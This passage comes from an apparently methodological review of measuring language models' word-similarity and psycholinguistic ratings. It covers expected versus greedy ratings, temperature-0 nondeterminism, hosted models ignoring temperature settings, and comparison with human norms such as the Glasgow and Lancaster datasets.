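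The expected ratings for *coast*/*beach* and *coast*/*shore* differ by about two thirds of a point. If one digit were sampled for each pair, the two digits would be in the same order as the expected ratings only 54% of the time. They would be tied 38% of the time and in the reverse order 8% of the time.

The expected rating can also mislead, as it does for *bank* and *shore*. A bank can be the side of a river or a place that lends money, and in this example the model splits its probability between the two senses. The average of 3.75 suggests the words are moderately similar, which is true of neither sense, and the model would never answer 3 or 4. The standard deviation shows that something is wrong, so it is worth keeping alongside the average.

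Greedy decoding can also exaggerate a difference. If one pair gets a 6 with probability 0.51 and a 5 with probability 0.49, and another pair has these probabilities reversed, greedy decoding gives ratings of 6 and 5, while the expected ratings are 5.51 and 5.49.

These errors don't always cancel out over a long list of items. If a model gives every pair a 6 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, the greedy average is 6 and the expected average is 5.6, however many pairs there are. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, cites Miller's warning that lowering the temperature can bias an evaluation in this way. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4.

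### How much the probabilities add

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared all three readings on the same 32,000 answers from eight chat-tuned models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. After each turn of 100 ten-turn conversations, the researchers asked each model to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was on a scale from 0 to 9. These are self-reports, not ratings of words, but the scores are calculated the same way. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B answered 5 and its expected rating was 5.29.

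The researchers first used entropy to measure how varied the ratings were under each method of reading the score. Entropy is 0 bits if a model always gives the same number, 1 bit if it uses two numbers equally often, and 3.32 bits, the maximum on this scale, if it uses ten numbers equally often. Greedy digits had between 0.53 and 1.06 bits on average, depending on the question, which is about as much variety as one or two numbers would give. Sampled digits had 0.87 to 1.69 bits, and expected ratings, sorted into ten bins, had 0.85 to 1.54.

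Variety alone doesn't make the scores informative, since random digits would vary the most. So the researchers also correlated each reading with the output of a probe that estimated the state in question from the model's hidden states at the start of its answer.

| State | Greedy digit | Sampled digit | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Interest | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
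| Focus | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Impulsivity | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The expected rating correlated most strongly with the probe for all four states, though the gap was tiny for impulsivity. Sampled digits varied about as much as expected ratings but correlated less strongly with the probe, presumably because some of their variation came from random sampling.

This result calls for caution because the probe used hidden states from the same position that produced the rating, and Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that it may partly have picked up the rating itself. A better match with the probe shows that the expected rating preserves more of what the model computed at that moment, but not that this was a feeling of interest or anything like it. Martorell and Bianchi also used expected ratings for their main finding, that ratings only weakly tracked the states measured before the question.

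For ratings of words, *Psycholinguistic Word Features* calculated both the direct answer and the expected rating, and reported the expected rating because it generally agreed better with people's ratings. In one example, Llama-3.2-3B rated the concreteness of *bicycle* at 4.73 and *bid* at 4.50, while people's averages were 6.81 and 3.42. The model put the two words in the same order as people did, but only 0.23 apart instead of 3.39.

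The study argues that a difference like the one between 1.01 and 1.02 has no psychological meaning, and it recalculated its correlations after rounding the ratings to whole numbers. Rounding usually changed the correlations little, so the agreement with people did not depend mainly on decimals. This doesn't make greedy decoding as good as averaging, because rounding an expected rating can give a different number from taking the most probable digit. For *bank* and *shore*, the expected rating would round to 4, while the most probable digit is 6.

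### Unstable scores, ties and three replacements

Much of the evidence on reading scores comes from judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times each, at a temperature of 0.7. The most stable judges gave their own most frequent rating only 70% to 80% of the time, and some others did so only 40% to 50% of the time.

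The judges also produced many ties. Each prompt came with two responses, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. On a scale from 1 to 5, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rated the preferred response higher in 50.1% of cases and at least as high in 92.6%, so it tied the two in 42.5%. On a scale from 1 to 10, it still tied them in 27.1%.

Girrbach and colleagues tried three replacements, which they call latent judges because they use information that the printed digit leaves out. The first is the expected rating. The second is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the response is good. The third is a probe trained on hidden states at the position where the rating would appear. The table shows how often each method scored the preferred response higher, averaged over ten benchmarks, with ties between ordinary ratings broken at random.

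| Model | Ordinary rating, 1–10 | Expected rating | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | not tested |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.73 |

For the first three models, the expected rating was clearly better at telling two responses apart, but it had almost no advantage in matching reference scores for single responses. The correlations with those scores were 0.59 with either method for Phi-4, 0.60 against 0.61 for Llama, and 0.64 against 0.63 for Selene-1. The reference scores were on a 5-point scale or were averages of such scores, which may have favoured ordinary ratings. These results suggest that, for word pairs, the expected rating will help most for ranking items that are close together,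 such as *shore* and *beach*.

The probability of "yes" matched the reference scores less well, with correlations of 0.52 or 0.53 for the same three models, because it was usually close to 0 or 1. If the researcher asked whether *coast* and *shore* were similar, the probability of "yes" might be a poor similarity rating for the same reason. A model can be nearly certain that two words are similar without representing them as nearly identical.

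The last two rows show that the expected rating can fail badly. Prometheus, a model trained for judging, did not follow the instruction to reply with only a rating. When the next token is unlikely to be a digit, the digits' probabilities are tiny, and averaging them gives a number with little connection to any judgment. Researchers can catch this by checking the digits' total probability before dividing by it. In Martorell and Bianchi's data, the ten digits together had 99.9% of the probability on average and never less than 72%.

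Qwen3 did follow the format, and Girrbach and colleagues attribute its failure to poorly calibrated token scores. When they had models rank 22 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, Qwen3's expected ratings had a correlation of −0.15 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.40 for its ordinary ratings.

Tokenization is also worth checking when an expected rating goes wrong like this. Some tokenizers split 10 into a 1 and a 0, so the probability of "1" as the next token includes every answer of 10. Suppose a model gives 10 a probability of 0.6 and 9 a probability of 0.4. The expected rating should be 9.6, but a program that uses only the next token's probabilities would calculate (1 × 0.6) + (9 × 0.4) = 4.2, and the best items would rank near the bottom. Whether or not this happened with Qwen3, the scale from 1 to 7 avoids the problem because every answer is a single digit. The program should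 still combine the probabilities of different tokens for the same digit, such as a 6 with and without a space before it, as Martorell and Bianchi did.

### A repeatable rating can still be wrong

Researchers often choose temperature 0 for reliability, and it does remove sampling noise, so the same question gets the same rating again. But this repeatability doesn't establish validity, which means that the rating measures what the researcher says it measures, because a model that answered 6 to everything would also be perfectly repeatable.

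*Can GPT replace human raters?* reports that GPT-3.5-turbo's familiarity ratings for Italian metaphors correlated at 0.98 between two sessions but at only 0.20 with human ratings. The less repeatable method sometimes agreed better with people. When GPT-4o-mini rated the imageability of 50 English metaphors, its ratings correlated at 0.66 between sessions through the ChatGPT website and 0.98 through the programming interface, but their correlations with human ratings were 0.56 and 0.42 respectively. Fifty items are too few to justify choosing the website, but the results show that the correlation between sessions is a poor guide to the correlation with human ratings.

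A precise rating can be just as misleading. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* reports that Gemma-2-9B's expected rating for how much people experience *lemon* by taste was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 5, while people's average rating was 4.45. The model must have put nearly all of its probability on 0, so reading the probabilities more carefully would give the same wrong answer.

The probabilities show how likely the model is to give each answer, and are not a direct view of how similar it represents two words to be. If half of human raters would give a pair a 5 and half a 6, a model that has learned how people answer could give each digit a probability of 0.5. Its expected rating of 5.5 would match the human average, but this could be no more than evaluative proficiency. *Can GPT replace human raters?* points out that the expected rating could mirror the averaging of ratings over human participants.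 The expected rating is a better measurement of the model's answer, but it doesn't show whether that answer reflects an internal semantic representation.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same answer

Greedy decoding has no random step, so the same prompt should always give the same digit. In practice it sometimes doesn't, because computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation. The order of additions can therefore change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

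But why would the order change from one call to the next? A common explanation is that a graphics processor does many additions in parallel and their order depends on which finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argues that this is mostly wrong for language models. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives results that are identical to the last bit. What changes is the company the request keeps:

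1. A server combines requests from different users into a batch and processes them together.
2. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, which the researcher can neither see nor control.
3. For different batch sizes, the software may divide up the same long sums differently to keep the processor busy.
4. The partial sums round differently, which slightly changes the hidden states and the final scores of the tokens.
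5. If two digits are nearly tied, the change can be enough to swap them.

*GYROval* reports that Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. When the software added numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. A single-digit rating has far fewer chances to diverge than a long completion because it is only one token.

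Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that a very small difference in probability can decide such a swap. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. At one point in an answer, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another run, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so greedy decoding chose "have".

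If those tokens had been a 6 and a 5, the greedy rating would have dropped by a whole point, while the expected rating, calculated from only these two answers, would have dropped from 5.53 to 5.50. The expected rating isn't perfectly repeatable either, but it moves in proportion to the numerical change.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) examined the probabilities themselves, using four models and several batch sizes. The probabilities varied significantly for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less for those near 0 or 1. The variation was similar in all four models. A pair on which the model puts almost all its probability on one digit should therefore get nearly the same rating each time, while the rating for a pair like *coast* and *beach* will vary a little even when the researcher reads the probabilities.

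Small differences can grow more in longer answers. Yuan and colleagues tested a small reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, on problems from a mathematics competition. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 settings was 9.15 percentage points with a 16-bit number format called BF16 and 0 with 32-bit numbers. For Llama-3.1-8B, which doesn't reason at length first, the standard deviation fell from 1.92 points to 0. Yuan and colleagues recommend using 32-bit precision for a single greedy run, or sampling several times and reporting error bars.

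Researchers who run an open model can also use software that keeps the order of additions fixed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a system, which slowed the model down by 34.35% on average. The system also lets the user set a seed for each request, so that sampled answers can be repeated. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed alone fixes the random draw but not the rounding. Someone using a commercial model has less control. *GYROval* found that hosted services offered no guarantee of identical results, and it quotes Anthropic's documentation as saying that results at temperature 0 "will not be fully deterministic".

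### Models that ignore temperature or hide their probabilities

A request for temperature 0 may also have no effect. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", first at temperature 1 and then at 0. The requests went through OpenRouter, which passes them on to the companies hosting the models. For 47 of the models, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards, the answers were about as varied at 0 as at 1.

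Parikh counted a model as applying the setting if its number of distinct answers, divided by the number of runs, fell by at least 0.05. A model that applies the setting would fail this test if its answers hardly varied to begin with, for example if it answered "oak" every time at temperature 1. The 47 may therefore include some models that did apply the setting, though documentation confirms that others don't. OpenRouter states that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature and that the service ignores the setting if a user sends it. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says the same of Claude Sonnet 5.

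OpenAI's reasoning models are more likely to reject the request openly. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message saying that only the default temperature of 1 was allowed. As of August 2025, documentation from Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, listed temperature and log probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models. Support for settings can differ by model, according to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, for example, accept both settings when reasoning is off.

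An ignored setting is worse than a rejected one because the researcher gets no warning, and could report in good faith that the temperature was 0 when the model was sampling. Repeating a few prompts is an easy check, provided that some of them are likely to split the model's probability between several ratings. With the probabilities for *coast* and *shore*, sampling at temperature 1 would give 20 sixes in a row about three times in 10,000. If 20 identical requests return a mix of fives, sixes and sevens, the model is almost certainly sampling. Small rounding differences could change which of two nearly tied digits is returned, but they would not usually produce three different answers.

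When a model's probabilities aren't available, the mean of repeated answers is the best available substitute for the expected rating. With 20 answers per pair, the standard error would be about 0.12 for *coast* and *shore* and about 0.17 for *coast* and *beach*. The expected ratings of the two pairs differ by 0.655, and the standard error of that difference would be about 0.21, so 20 answers per pair would usually be enough to rank them correctly. Pairs with closer ratings need many more answers, because halving the standard error takes four times as many. The researcher should report the number of answers and their spread, and record the temperature as unknown or default if it can't be set.

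A reasoning model may reason differently each time it answers, which can lead to different ratings. The mean rating over repeated runs includes this variation. An expected rating calculated from the final-digit probabilities of one run doesn't, so it might be misleading even if the provider revealed those probabilities. For example, once the model has written that the two words are close to synonyms and deserve a 6, the probability of a 6 may be nearly 1, although another run could have argued for a 5.

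## Checking the ratings against human norms

In the invented study, the model gave *coast* and *shore* an expected rating of 6.155. To judge whether that is sensible, most researchers compare it with a human norm, which is the average of many people's ratings of the same item under the same instructions. Psychologists collect norms mainly to choose and match the words in their experiments. The Glasgow norms cover 5,553 English words and include ratings of valence (how good or bad a thing is) and arousal (how exciting or calming it is). For the Lancaster norms, about 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what a word refers to through six senses and through actions with five parts of the body.

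### How much agreement is possible

People disagree about words, so an average over a few raters is partly chance. If the ratings of any two people correlate at r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over n people:

reliability = n r / (1 + (n − 1) r)

Conde and colleagues expect r to be at least 0.2 for ratings of this kind. At 0.2, an average over 16 people has a reliability of 0.80. (Their own worked example goes wrong. If 12 raters give a reliability of 0.60, the formula requires 32 raters to reach 0.80, and not about 19.) Reliability in turn limits how well a model can agree with the norms:

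highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the norms × reliability of the model's ratings)

If the norms have a reliability of 0.80, even a model that always repeats its ratings exactly can be expected to correlate with them at no more than √0.80, or about 0.89. A correlation of 0.75 would then be about 0.14 below the limit, rather than 0.25.

Averaging also explains how a model can agree with people better than they agree with one another. Suppose any two people's ratings correlate at 0.36. The average over a very large group would correlate with each person's ratings at √0.36, or 0.6. A model that predicted this average perfectly would agree with each person more closely than another person would, without judging words the way any one person does.

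### Comparing ratings and comparing distances

The simplest comparison is to correlate the human and model ratings item by item. Representational similarity analysis instead compares how the words relate to one another in each set of ratings. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with *pasta*, *noodles* and *roses*. Pasta and roses may both get high ratings for smell, but people still consider pasta more similar to noodles. Here are some invented ratings on a scale from 0 to 5.

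| Word | People, smell | People, taste | Model, smell | Model, taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *pasta* | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| *noodles* | 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| *roses* | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The model ranks the words in the same order as people do for both smell and taste, so both rank correlations are 1. For the other comparison, the researcher treats each word's two ratings as a point and measures the straight-line distance between points. In the human ratings, *pasta* and *noodles* are √((3 − 2)² + (5 − 4)²) = 1.41 apart.

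| Pair | Distance, people | Distance, model |
|---|---|---|
| *pasta*, *noodles* | 1.41 | 4.12 |
| *noodles*, *roses* | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| *pasta*, *roses* | 5.39 | 2.24 |

In the human ratings *pasta* is closest to *noodles*, but in the model's ratings it is closest to *roses*. The ranks of the three distances differ by 1, 1 and 2, so their rank correlation is 1 − 6(1 + 1 + 4) / (3 × 8) = −0.5. A real model's ratings can also disagree with human ratings, as Llama's did when Bollepally and colleagues changed the prompt.

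When the items are pairs, as in the invented study, the two comparisons are the same. A similarity rating for *coast* and *shore* already measures how far apart the words are, so correlating the ratings pair by pair is a representational similarity analysis. Despite its name, the method compares whatever numbers the researcher supplies, so distances calculated from ratings describe only the ratings, and a researcher who wants to describe the hidden states has to calculate distances from those states.

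### Where models agree with people

Xu and colleagues compared ratings from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini with human ratings from the Glasgow and Lancaster norms. The comparison covered about 4,442 words and 18 dimensions, and each model rated the words four times. On most of the seven Glasgow dimensions, the models' average ratings had correlations above 0.5 with the human averages, and GPT-3.5 reached 0.90 for valence. Agreement was significantly weaker on the Lancaster dimensions.

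The researchers also correlated the ratings from each run of a model with each person's ratings, and each person's ratings with every other person's. The table shows the number of cases in which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

| Kind of dimension | All four models | GPT-4 only |
|---|---|---|
| Glasgow (valence, arousal, concreteness and others) | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
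| Lancaster, senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Lancaster, bodily action | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Representational similarity analysis gave slightly different results. For the OpenAI models, agreement with individual people was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower for the senses than for the Glasgow dimensions, but 0.20 to 0.22 lower for bodily action. For the Google models, it was about 0.23 lower for both the senses and bodily action.

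Xu and colleagues suggest that language alone gives a model too little information about sensation and movement. They point out that GPT-4, which trained on images as well as text, improved most over GPT-3.5 on dimensions closely tied to vision. The strength of a dimension's tie to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but only 26% from PaLM to Gemini. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the newer models presumably differ from the older ones in more than their training on images. The low agreement on bodily action may also be due to the Lancaster instructions, which showed people pictures of the body parts. Models that accept only text, such as GPT-3.5, could not have used the pictures. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* left out the bodily action ratings because the instructions relied on pictures.

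In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) collected new norms instead. Twenty Mandarin speakers and five models rated 766 nouns and verbs from eight spoken stories on ten dimensions, including motor content, space, animacy, emotion and causality. Each model rated the words one at a time, in five runs through the whole set. The correlation between runs ranged from 0.75 for DeepSeek-V3 to 0.89 for GPT-4o. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging five such runs gives a reliability of 0.94 to 0.98, so noise in the models' ratings can explain little of their disagreement with people.

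All the correlations between model and human ratings were significant except GPT-3.5's on causality. The researchers ranked the models by size using outside estimates, so the ranking is rough. Agreement with human ratings rose with model size on eight of the ten dimensions, but did not rise significantly on emotion or animacy. The researchers also used both sets of ratings to predict brain activity that a storyteller shared with 22 listeners, and reported that people and models differed most on animacy, emotion and socialness.

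The representational similarity analysis by Hong and colleagues measured distances between the ten dimensions, not the words. It can show whether words that score high for motor content also tend to score high for space, but not whether the model places *coast* near *shore*. A model can get relations between dimensions right and still rate the items badly, as a study of metaphors shows. In *LLMs replicate metaphor norms based on word co-occurrence*, Pissani, Jobanputra and Demberg (2026) had eight open models rate 300 two-word metaphors such as *sharp mind*. In the human norms, familiar metaphors also tended to be rated as apt (the image suits the thing described), with a correlation of 0.75 between the two ratings. All eight models reproduced this link, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.69, but their aptness ratings correlated with human ones at only 0.24 to 0.47.

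Unreliable norms can't explain those low figures. The best model's aptness ratings for metaphors in context correlated with human ratings at 0.46, although both sets of ratings were reliable enough to allow a correlation of about 0.83. For familiarity in context, the best model reached 0.77 out of a possible 0.89. Pissani and colleagues think the models do well on familiarity because it reflects how often words occur together. If so, agreement on familiarity is poor evidence about meaning, since a model can learn how often *sharp mind* occurs without relating sharpness to intelligence.

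*Can GPT replace human raters?* found similarly uneven agreement across 687 English and Italian metaphors. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ones at 0.79 for comprehensibility but only 0.37 for the imageability of English metaphors. For familiarity, the correlation was 0.77 on Italian metaphors about mental traits ("parents are shields") and 0.60 on those about physical traits ("some singers are nightingales"). This gap is uncertain because there were only 62 metaphors of each kind, but it is in the same direction as Xu and colleagues' results.

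That study also replaced human ratings with GPT's in earlier analyses of how people process metaphors. GPT-4o's familiarity ratings were almost as good as human ratings at predicting how quickly people judged whether 64 metaphors made sense. Human imageability ratings predicted people's brain responses, but the models' imageability ratings did not. Pissani and colleagues tried the same substitution with 24 metaphors from a reading experiment. In the original analysis, people responded more slowly when the metaphor's image was more concrete, but none of the eight models' concreteness ratings reproduced this effect.

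### What the agreement might rest on

High agreement shows that a model can predict human ratings. Sometimes researchers explicitly ask it to do so. In their published arousal prompt, Xu and colleagues tell the model to indicate "how arousing human beings think each word is". Models can aim for this kind of result. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* found that they could adjust their answers to a questionnaire to reach a target score. How a model arrives at its predictions remains an open question, and it could do so in several ways that don't require anything like a human organisation of meanings.

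#### Published norms in the training data

The Glasgow and Lancaster norms are both available online, so a model may have seen the numbers that researchers use to test it. Conde and colleagues describe three ways to address this. If the model is fully open, researchers can search its training data. With any model, they can use new ratings or ratings published after the model's training data ends, though outsiders usually can't verify that date. They can also use methods that detect whether a model has trained on a particular text, but these can miss cases.

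New human ratings are the most convincing check, and several teams have used them. Conde and colleagues describe a check in which about 20 people each rated 100 words for valence or 100 for arousal. The model's estimates correlated with these ratings at more than 0.9. Hong and colleagues recruited their own raters, and Pissani and colleagues used norms published in 2026, so the models are unlikely to have memorised either set.

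*Can GPT replace human raters?* covers 687 metaphors, 364 of which were not online before the models' training data ended. If the models had mainly recalled published ratings, they should have done worse on these. But agreement was strongest for comprehensibility, and those human ratings came from a dataset that was not online. For imageability, GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings was 0.37 for the English metaphors, whose ratings were online, and 0.65 for the Italian ones, whose ratings were not. The languages and items differ, so this doesn't prove that earlier exposure had no effect, but it does make simple recall a poor explanation of the agreement.

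Testing a model on unpublished norms doesn't rule out a subtler effect of published ones. Conde and colleagues report that a model trained further on 2,000 human estimates of the age at which people learn Spanish words became better at estimating it for other words too. Norms in the original training data could have a similar effect by teaching the model how people use a rating scale. The model would still need information about a new word to rate it, but it would have learned from human ratings how to turn that information into a number, which is a form of evaluative proficiency.

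#### Explicit knowledge about words

A model may also answer from facts that people have written down, such as that *shore* is a synonym of *coast*. Researchers can check for this by using items that no reference book describes. The metaphors in the study by Pissani and colleagues included phrases adapted from poetry, such as *unkempt afternoon*, but the published correlations don't separate these from common phrases such as *cold feet*. A researcher could also invent a word, so that the model has no stored synonym for it, then use it in a few sentences without defining it and ask how similar it is to *coast*.

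Another check is to ask the model about a property that people can measure but can't easily describe. Clark, Arriaga and colleagues (2026) did this with memorability and reading times in *To Words and Beyond*. The memorability scores came from experiments in which people saw a series of words or sentences and had to spot repeats. "Does olive oil work for tanning?" scored 0.98 out of 1, and "We want to make it better" scored 0.56. People judge memorability poorly; in earlier research that Clark and colleagues cite, human ratings of how memorable sentences were had a correlation of only 0.24 with the measured scores.

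The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 to estimate each score directly. They then fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on a quarter of the data and tested them on the rest. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the human data that the predictions account for. The last column gives the result for a regression on a few simple predictors, such as word frequency.

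| Human measure | Prompt only | After fine-tuning | Simple predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word memorability | about 0 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.28 |
| Sentence memorability | about 0 | 0.45–0.49 | 0.32 |
| Reading time, key presses | 0.02–0.05 | 0.15–0.21 | 0.08 |
| Reading time, eye-tracking | 0.27 | 0.08–0.57 | below 0.57 |

The explicit-knowledge explanation predicts roughly this pattern. Long and rare words are well known to take longer to read, and the prompt told the models to consider how difficult each word was. Memorability has no comparable rule of thumb, and the prompted estimates of it were useless. Clark and colleagues mention another possible explanation: reading times depend partly on how predictable a word is, and language models are trained to predict words.

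With prompting alone, the models' memorability ratings showed no agreement with human norms. After fine-tuning on only 527 example words, the models reached an R² above 0.5 on words that were not among the examples. Clark and colleagues take this as a sign that the models already had the relevant information and that a little training made it available. If they are right, prompting without fine-tuning badly understated what the models represented, which fits the description of prompted ratings as a cautious measure. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have taught the models something new about memorability. A few hundred examples seem too few to do this from nothing, but fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the result is not direct evidence about the original model.

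Fine-tuning is also an unreliable way to reveal hidden knowledge. It improved GPT-4o-mini's performance on the eye-tracking data but worsened Gemma's and Qwen's. A researcher who tested only the fine-tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen would have wrongly concluded that these two models had almost no information about reading times.

#### Habits in using the scale

Response bias is the tendency to prefer certain answers whatever the item. If it shifts every rating by the same amount, it can't explain why a model's ratings agree with people's, because correlations and distances stay the same. It can create agreement only if it affects some words more than others, and affects people and models alike. For example, both might rate unfamiliar words near the middle of the scale.

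An invented example shows how Kriegmair and Wulff separated uniform shifts in a model's ratings from its judgments of particular words. Model A rates the arousal of *storm* at 7 and *sofa* at 3, while model B rates them at 5 and 3. The overall mean is 4.5. The average rating for *storm* is 1.5 above that mean, and model A's average rating is 0.5 above it. Adding both differences to the overall mean predicts that model A will rate *storm* at 6.5. Its actual rating is 7, so the remaining 0.5 is model A's deviation on that word.

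The real data covered 107,083 words and 14 kinds of norm. In these data, the deviations accounted for 4.8% of the variation for valence and 34.0% for how strongly a word is associated with men or women. In simulated data without such deviations, the same analysis attributed at most 0.033% of the variation to them, so they are not just noise.

The deviations could still reflect how a model uses the rating scale. In the example, model A may represent storms as especially exciting, or it may simply spread its ratings more widely than model B. Its calculated deviation would be the same either way. Another analysis by Kriegmair and Wulff makes wide spreading an unlikely explanation for the whole result. They predicted each model's deviations on one norm from deviations on the other 13. A model's own deviations predicted them between 1.74 and 3.43 times as well as other models' deviations did.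 If models differed only in how widely they spread their ratings, their deviations would follow the same pattern across words, so other models' deviations should predict a model's deviations about as well as its own do.

The models' average correlations with human norms ranged from 0.48 to 0.67. Kriegmair and Wulff conclude that models' semantic representations are partly their own, not just noisy approximations of human judgment. But their evidence consists entirely of ratings, which show that each model has a stable way of rating particular words. Several accounts of what happens inside the model are compatible with this.

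Changing the instructions is another way to look for habits. Xu and colleagues repeated part of their study with other published norms, which used different wording for the same or related qualities. GPT-3.5's correlation with human ratings of valence was 0.83 on these norms, compared with 0.90 on the Glasgow norms, and most other results were similarly close. Gemini's arousal ratings were an exception. The team ran this check only on dimensions where agreement had been strong, so it can't show whether different wording would have helped on dimensions where agreement had been weak.

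Pissani and colleagues got less reassuring results when they changed the form of the answer. They asked models which word of a metaphor carries the figurative meaning, once on a numeric scale and once as a choice between "first", "second" and "both". On the numeric scale, the ratings of Qwen3-Next, one of the larger models, correlated with human ratings at 0.81. When it had to choose a category, its agreement with human labels had a kappa of only 0.07, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The two statistics are not directly comparable, and the researchers assigned the categories while participants provided the numeric ratings. But such a large drop suggests that the model's success depended on the numeric format. Another model, Apriel, did well in both formats, with a correlation of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.71.

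The models in that study also favoured the ends of the scale, while people spread their ratings more evenly. On the set of 24 metaphors, three models gave every item the same aptness rating. A correlation with human ratings can't be calculated when the model's ratings don't vary, so the failure may reflect how these models use a scale more than how they represent metaphors.

### Similarity ratings as a map

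Ogg and colleagues argue that prompted similarity ratings can be treated as a map of a model's semantic space. Psychologists have long asked people to rate the similarity of every pair in a set of items, then plotted the items so that similar ones lie close together. The same procedure works for a chat model whose hidden states outsiders can't inspect. Because representational similarity analysis needs only the ratings, researchers can use it to compare people with models, or one model with another, without knowing how any of them works internally.

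A map is also a harder test of a model than a single rating. The 67 words in the study by Ogg and colleagues form 2,211 pairs, and a model has to rate them all consistently with one another. Memorising a few well-known pairs such as *coast* and *shore* would hardly help. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.740 with the average ratings of eight people, and at 0.758 when the prompt left out the participant's name. For GPT-4, the correlation stayed between 0.687 and 0.699 as the temperature was varied from 0.01 to 1.5.

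Part of this agreement comes from telling broad categories apart, which is easy. The words fell into four categories (humans, animals, natural objects and man-made objects), and the better models gave ratings near zero to most pairs from different categories, such as *cow* and *phone*. But category membership alone cannot explain GPT-4o's correlation of 0.781 with human ratings on pairs from the same category, such as *cow* and *goat*. Its correlation on pairs from different categories was 0.598, so its ratings missed some of the finer distinctions that people draw between unrelated things.

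GloVe is an older method that gives each word a fixed vector based on which words occur near it in text. The similarities between its vectors correlated with human ratings at 0.643 overall and 0.801 within categories, slightly better than GPT-4o. GloVe can't follow instructions or answer questions, so this result shows that vectors learned from text can produce human-like similarities without any skill at rating, which helps the case for a map. The comparison also suggests that ratings can understate what a model has learned. GPT-3.5's ratings reached only 0.456, but it seems unlikely that that model, which is much larger than GloVe, had learned less about these words.

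Models' mistakes can also be informative. According to Conde and colleagues, Trott found that GPT-4 rates antonyms as more similar than people do. Words such as *hot* and *cold* occur in similar contexts, so methods based on context often give them similar vectors. The error would be expected if GPT-4's ratings followed such vectors, but not if the model merely reproduced human norms. It could also arise if the model rated association instead of similarity, which could be tested by changing the instructions.

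The most serious difficulty is that the model's ratings change with how the researcher presents the items. Ogg and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to rate pictures of the objects. Its ratings of the pictures correlated with its ratings of the words at 0.478 for one set of pictures and 0.527 for another. For people, the correlation was 0.729, even though their word and picture judgments came from different groups doing different tasks. If the ratings described a single space of concepts, the word *cow* and a picture of a cow should have been in nearly the same place. The model may have one space that its handling of images reflects poorly, or it may have several, and we can't tell which from ratings alone.

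A model that had learned to predict how people judge similarity would produce coherent ratings, but those ratings would describe human judgments. The model might rely on quite different relations between words when it writes or translates. Ogg and colleagues did not compare their ratings with the hidden states of the models that gave them. They propose this as future work and suggest making the comparison layer by layer while the model answers.

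## Checking the ratings against the model's word probabilities

To test whether a model's ratings fit how it uses the same words in ordinary text, researchers need a second measurement of the same model. They usually use the probabilities it gives to words, because a language model first learns by predicting text. Comparing the ratings with human norms only shows whether they match people's judgments.

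### Measuring without asking

One well-used test item is a pair of sentences, "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". In a direct measurement, the researcher gives the model only the shared beginning, "The archer released the", and compares the probabilities of the two possible last words. Nobody asks the model for an opinion. Suppose it gives *arrow* a probability of 0.30 and *interview* a probability of 0.0003. The size of its preference is the difference between the logarithms:

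log 0.30 − log 0.0003 = −1.20 + 8.11 = 6.91

A positive number means that the model prefers *arrow*. The same method works for whole sentences, whose log probability is a sum over their words:

log P(sentence) = Σₜ log P(wordₜ | all earlier words)

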